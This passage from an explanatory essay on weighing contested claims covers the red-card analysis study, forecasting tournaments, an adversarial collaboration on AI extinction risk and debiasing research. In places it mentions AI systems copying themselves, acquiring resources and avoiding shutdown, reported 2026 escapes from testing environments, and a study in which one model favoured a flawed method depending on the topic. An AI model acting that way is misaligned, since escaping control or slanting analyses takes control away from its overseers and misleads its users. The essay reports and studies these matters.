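Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the differences.

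Using several teams does not make any team less biased, but it shows how much the answer depends on choices that a single paper would hide. A reader who saw only the odds ratio of 2.93 would not have known that another competent team could get 0.89. Teams that share a bias, such as a financial stake in the technology, can still agree on a wrong answer. It would therefore help to recruit teams from both sides of a dispute and let them criticise each other's methods before anyone sees the results.

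### Bets and scored forecasts

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarce. He lost and paid Simon $576, but later calculations suggest that he would have won in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900. A bet makes both sides state a specific prediction, but one result is weak evidence of who understands the subject better. Suppose an advocate gives an event an 80 per cent chance and a critic gives it 40 per cent. If the event happens, an observer who trusted them equally beforehand should be only 67 per cent confident that the advocate understands the subject better.

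Scoring many forecasts is more informative than scoring a few. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and 38 of the survey's 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the experts were further off on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. The experts expected faster progress in both cases, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about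 equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This is a good reason to ignore a confident individual, whether advocate or critic, when a group forecast is available.

The scores could not settle the argument about long-term danger, because accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk. Scoring mainly lets other people measure a forecaster's bias. It does not remove the bias, and neither did paying for accuracy in the wheat-price and debating experiments.

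### Collaboration between opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change each of their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

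The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance that AI would cause extinction below 1 per cent. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. The project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recommended some of the concerned participants.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics typically worked for 80 hours and the concerned participants for 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent. On these calls, they summarised each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually expected by 2030, would change people's minds. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and detailed forecasts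 on four.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. Five sceptics raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

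Misunderstanding does not explain the gap well, because each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side did. For example, the sceptics argued that killing everyone is hard and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and their opponents named both points when asked to summarise the sceptics' arguments.

Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so a sceptic at 0.1 per cent can expect at most a

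0.1 / 1 = 10 per cent

chance of ever reaching 1 per cent.

The two groups were much closer on longer-term questions. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would exceed human thinking in nearly all economically useful fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450. Sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that humans have driven many less intelligent animals to extinction.

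Rosenberg and colleagues left open whether motives also mattered. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, which could reflect loyalty or sensible trust in people who might have learned something. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suspected the concerned group's motives more, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while the superforecasters had little to lose by moving to 2 per cent. But the superforecasters had built their reputations on expecting slow change. The institute also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and such people are probably harder to persuade than most.

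The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 escapes from testing environments are at least close to such demonstrations, so asking the same 22 people again would be a good test of whether they meant it.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scientists who had worked with their opponents said that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. Outsiders may gain more than the participants, because the process shows them where the two sides really differ. Koçak and colleagues tried to reveal such differences using podcast interviews, and found that 76 per cent of conclusions about AI rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers most often left out value judgements.

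### Correcting one's own reasoning

Kenyon and Beaulac (2014) conclude in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* that learning about biases does little by itself to help people avoid them. They think the main reason may be the bias blind spot. Asking oneself "Am I being fair?" may even backfire by making people more confident that they are. Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield are slightly more hopeful in *Giving Debiasing Away*, because short lessons reduced some errors in some studies.

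Instructions to consider the opposite have worked better. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on both sides. Telling them to be as objective as possible had no effect, but telling them to ask whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite removed most of the bias in their ratings. Some difference in those ratings can be reasonable, as the nuclear plant example showed, so the instruction may also lead people to ignore what they already know. It is most useful for criticisms that don't depend on the result, such as a small sample.

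Asking people to think of more alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they found the task difficult and took this as a sign that there were few alternatives. People also rarely think to consider the opposite unless an experimenter reminds them. Kenyon and Beaulac therefore recommend changing procedures and surroundings instead of relying on willpower. For example, a panel could require every member to write the best case against a proposal before voting.

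### Could an AI model act as a neutral judge?

An AI model's training can give it strong prior beliefs, even though it has no shares or career to protect. Yang gave AI agents made-up medical records in which one flawed method of analysis hid a real harm. GLM-5.2 preferred that method in 72 per cent of runs when the records described a vaccine and 40 per cent when they described alcohol. Yang then changed the data so that the same flaw created a false sign of harm. GLM-5.2 now never preferred the method for the vaccine, but did so in 20 per cent of runs for alcohol. An honest prior belief about vaccines would not easily explain this reversal. Not every model behaved this way, as GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the flawed method in either version of the data. In the first version, GLM-5.2 concluded in every run that alcohol was harmful, but in only 12 per cent of runs that the vaccine was. Clearer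 instructions about what to estimate, and about which measurements came after the exposure, raised the vaccine figure to 46 per cent and left the alcohol figure unchanged. Users can run a similar check by giving a model the same evidence twice, once with the technology's name replaced by "X". This check is particularly important in disputes about AI, where the model's developer has a stake in the answer.

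### A procedure for a contested claim

1. Write down how likely the claim seems and what would change your mind. Participants in the AI risk project had to do this, and it showed where they differed even though it did not bring them together.
2. Judge the method before finding out who paid. Kesselheim's doctors marked down rigorous and weak company trials alike, and advisers judged investments better before they knew about a commission.
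3. Then look up the speaker's stake, and don't treat its disclosure as a sign of honesty. Advisers in the coin experiment exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict.
4. Compare the published result with the original plan, if there is one. Far fewer heart trials reported a benefit once researchers had to register their main outcome.
5. Look for another analysis of the same data, preferably by someone who hoped for a different answer. The football teams' results show how much a single analysis can hide.
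6. If the claim is a forecast, compare it with a group forecast and the current trend, which individual experts often fail to beat.
7. Ask whether the same study would have seemed as good, or as bad, if it had found the opposite. Lord and colleagues found that this worked when a general instruction to be objective did not.
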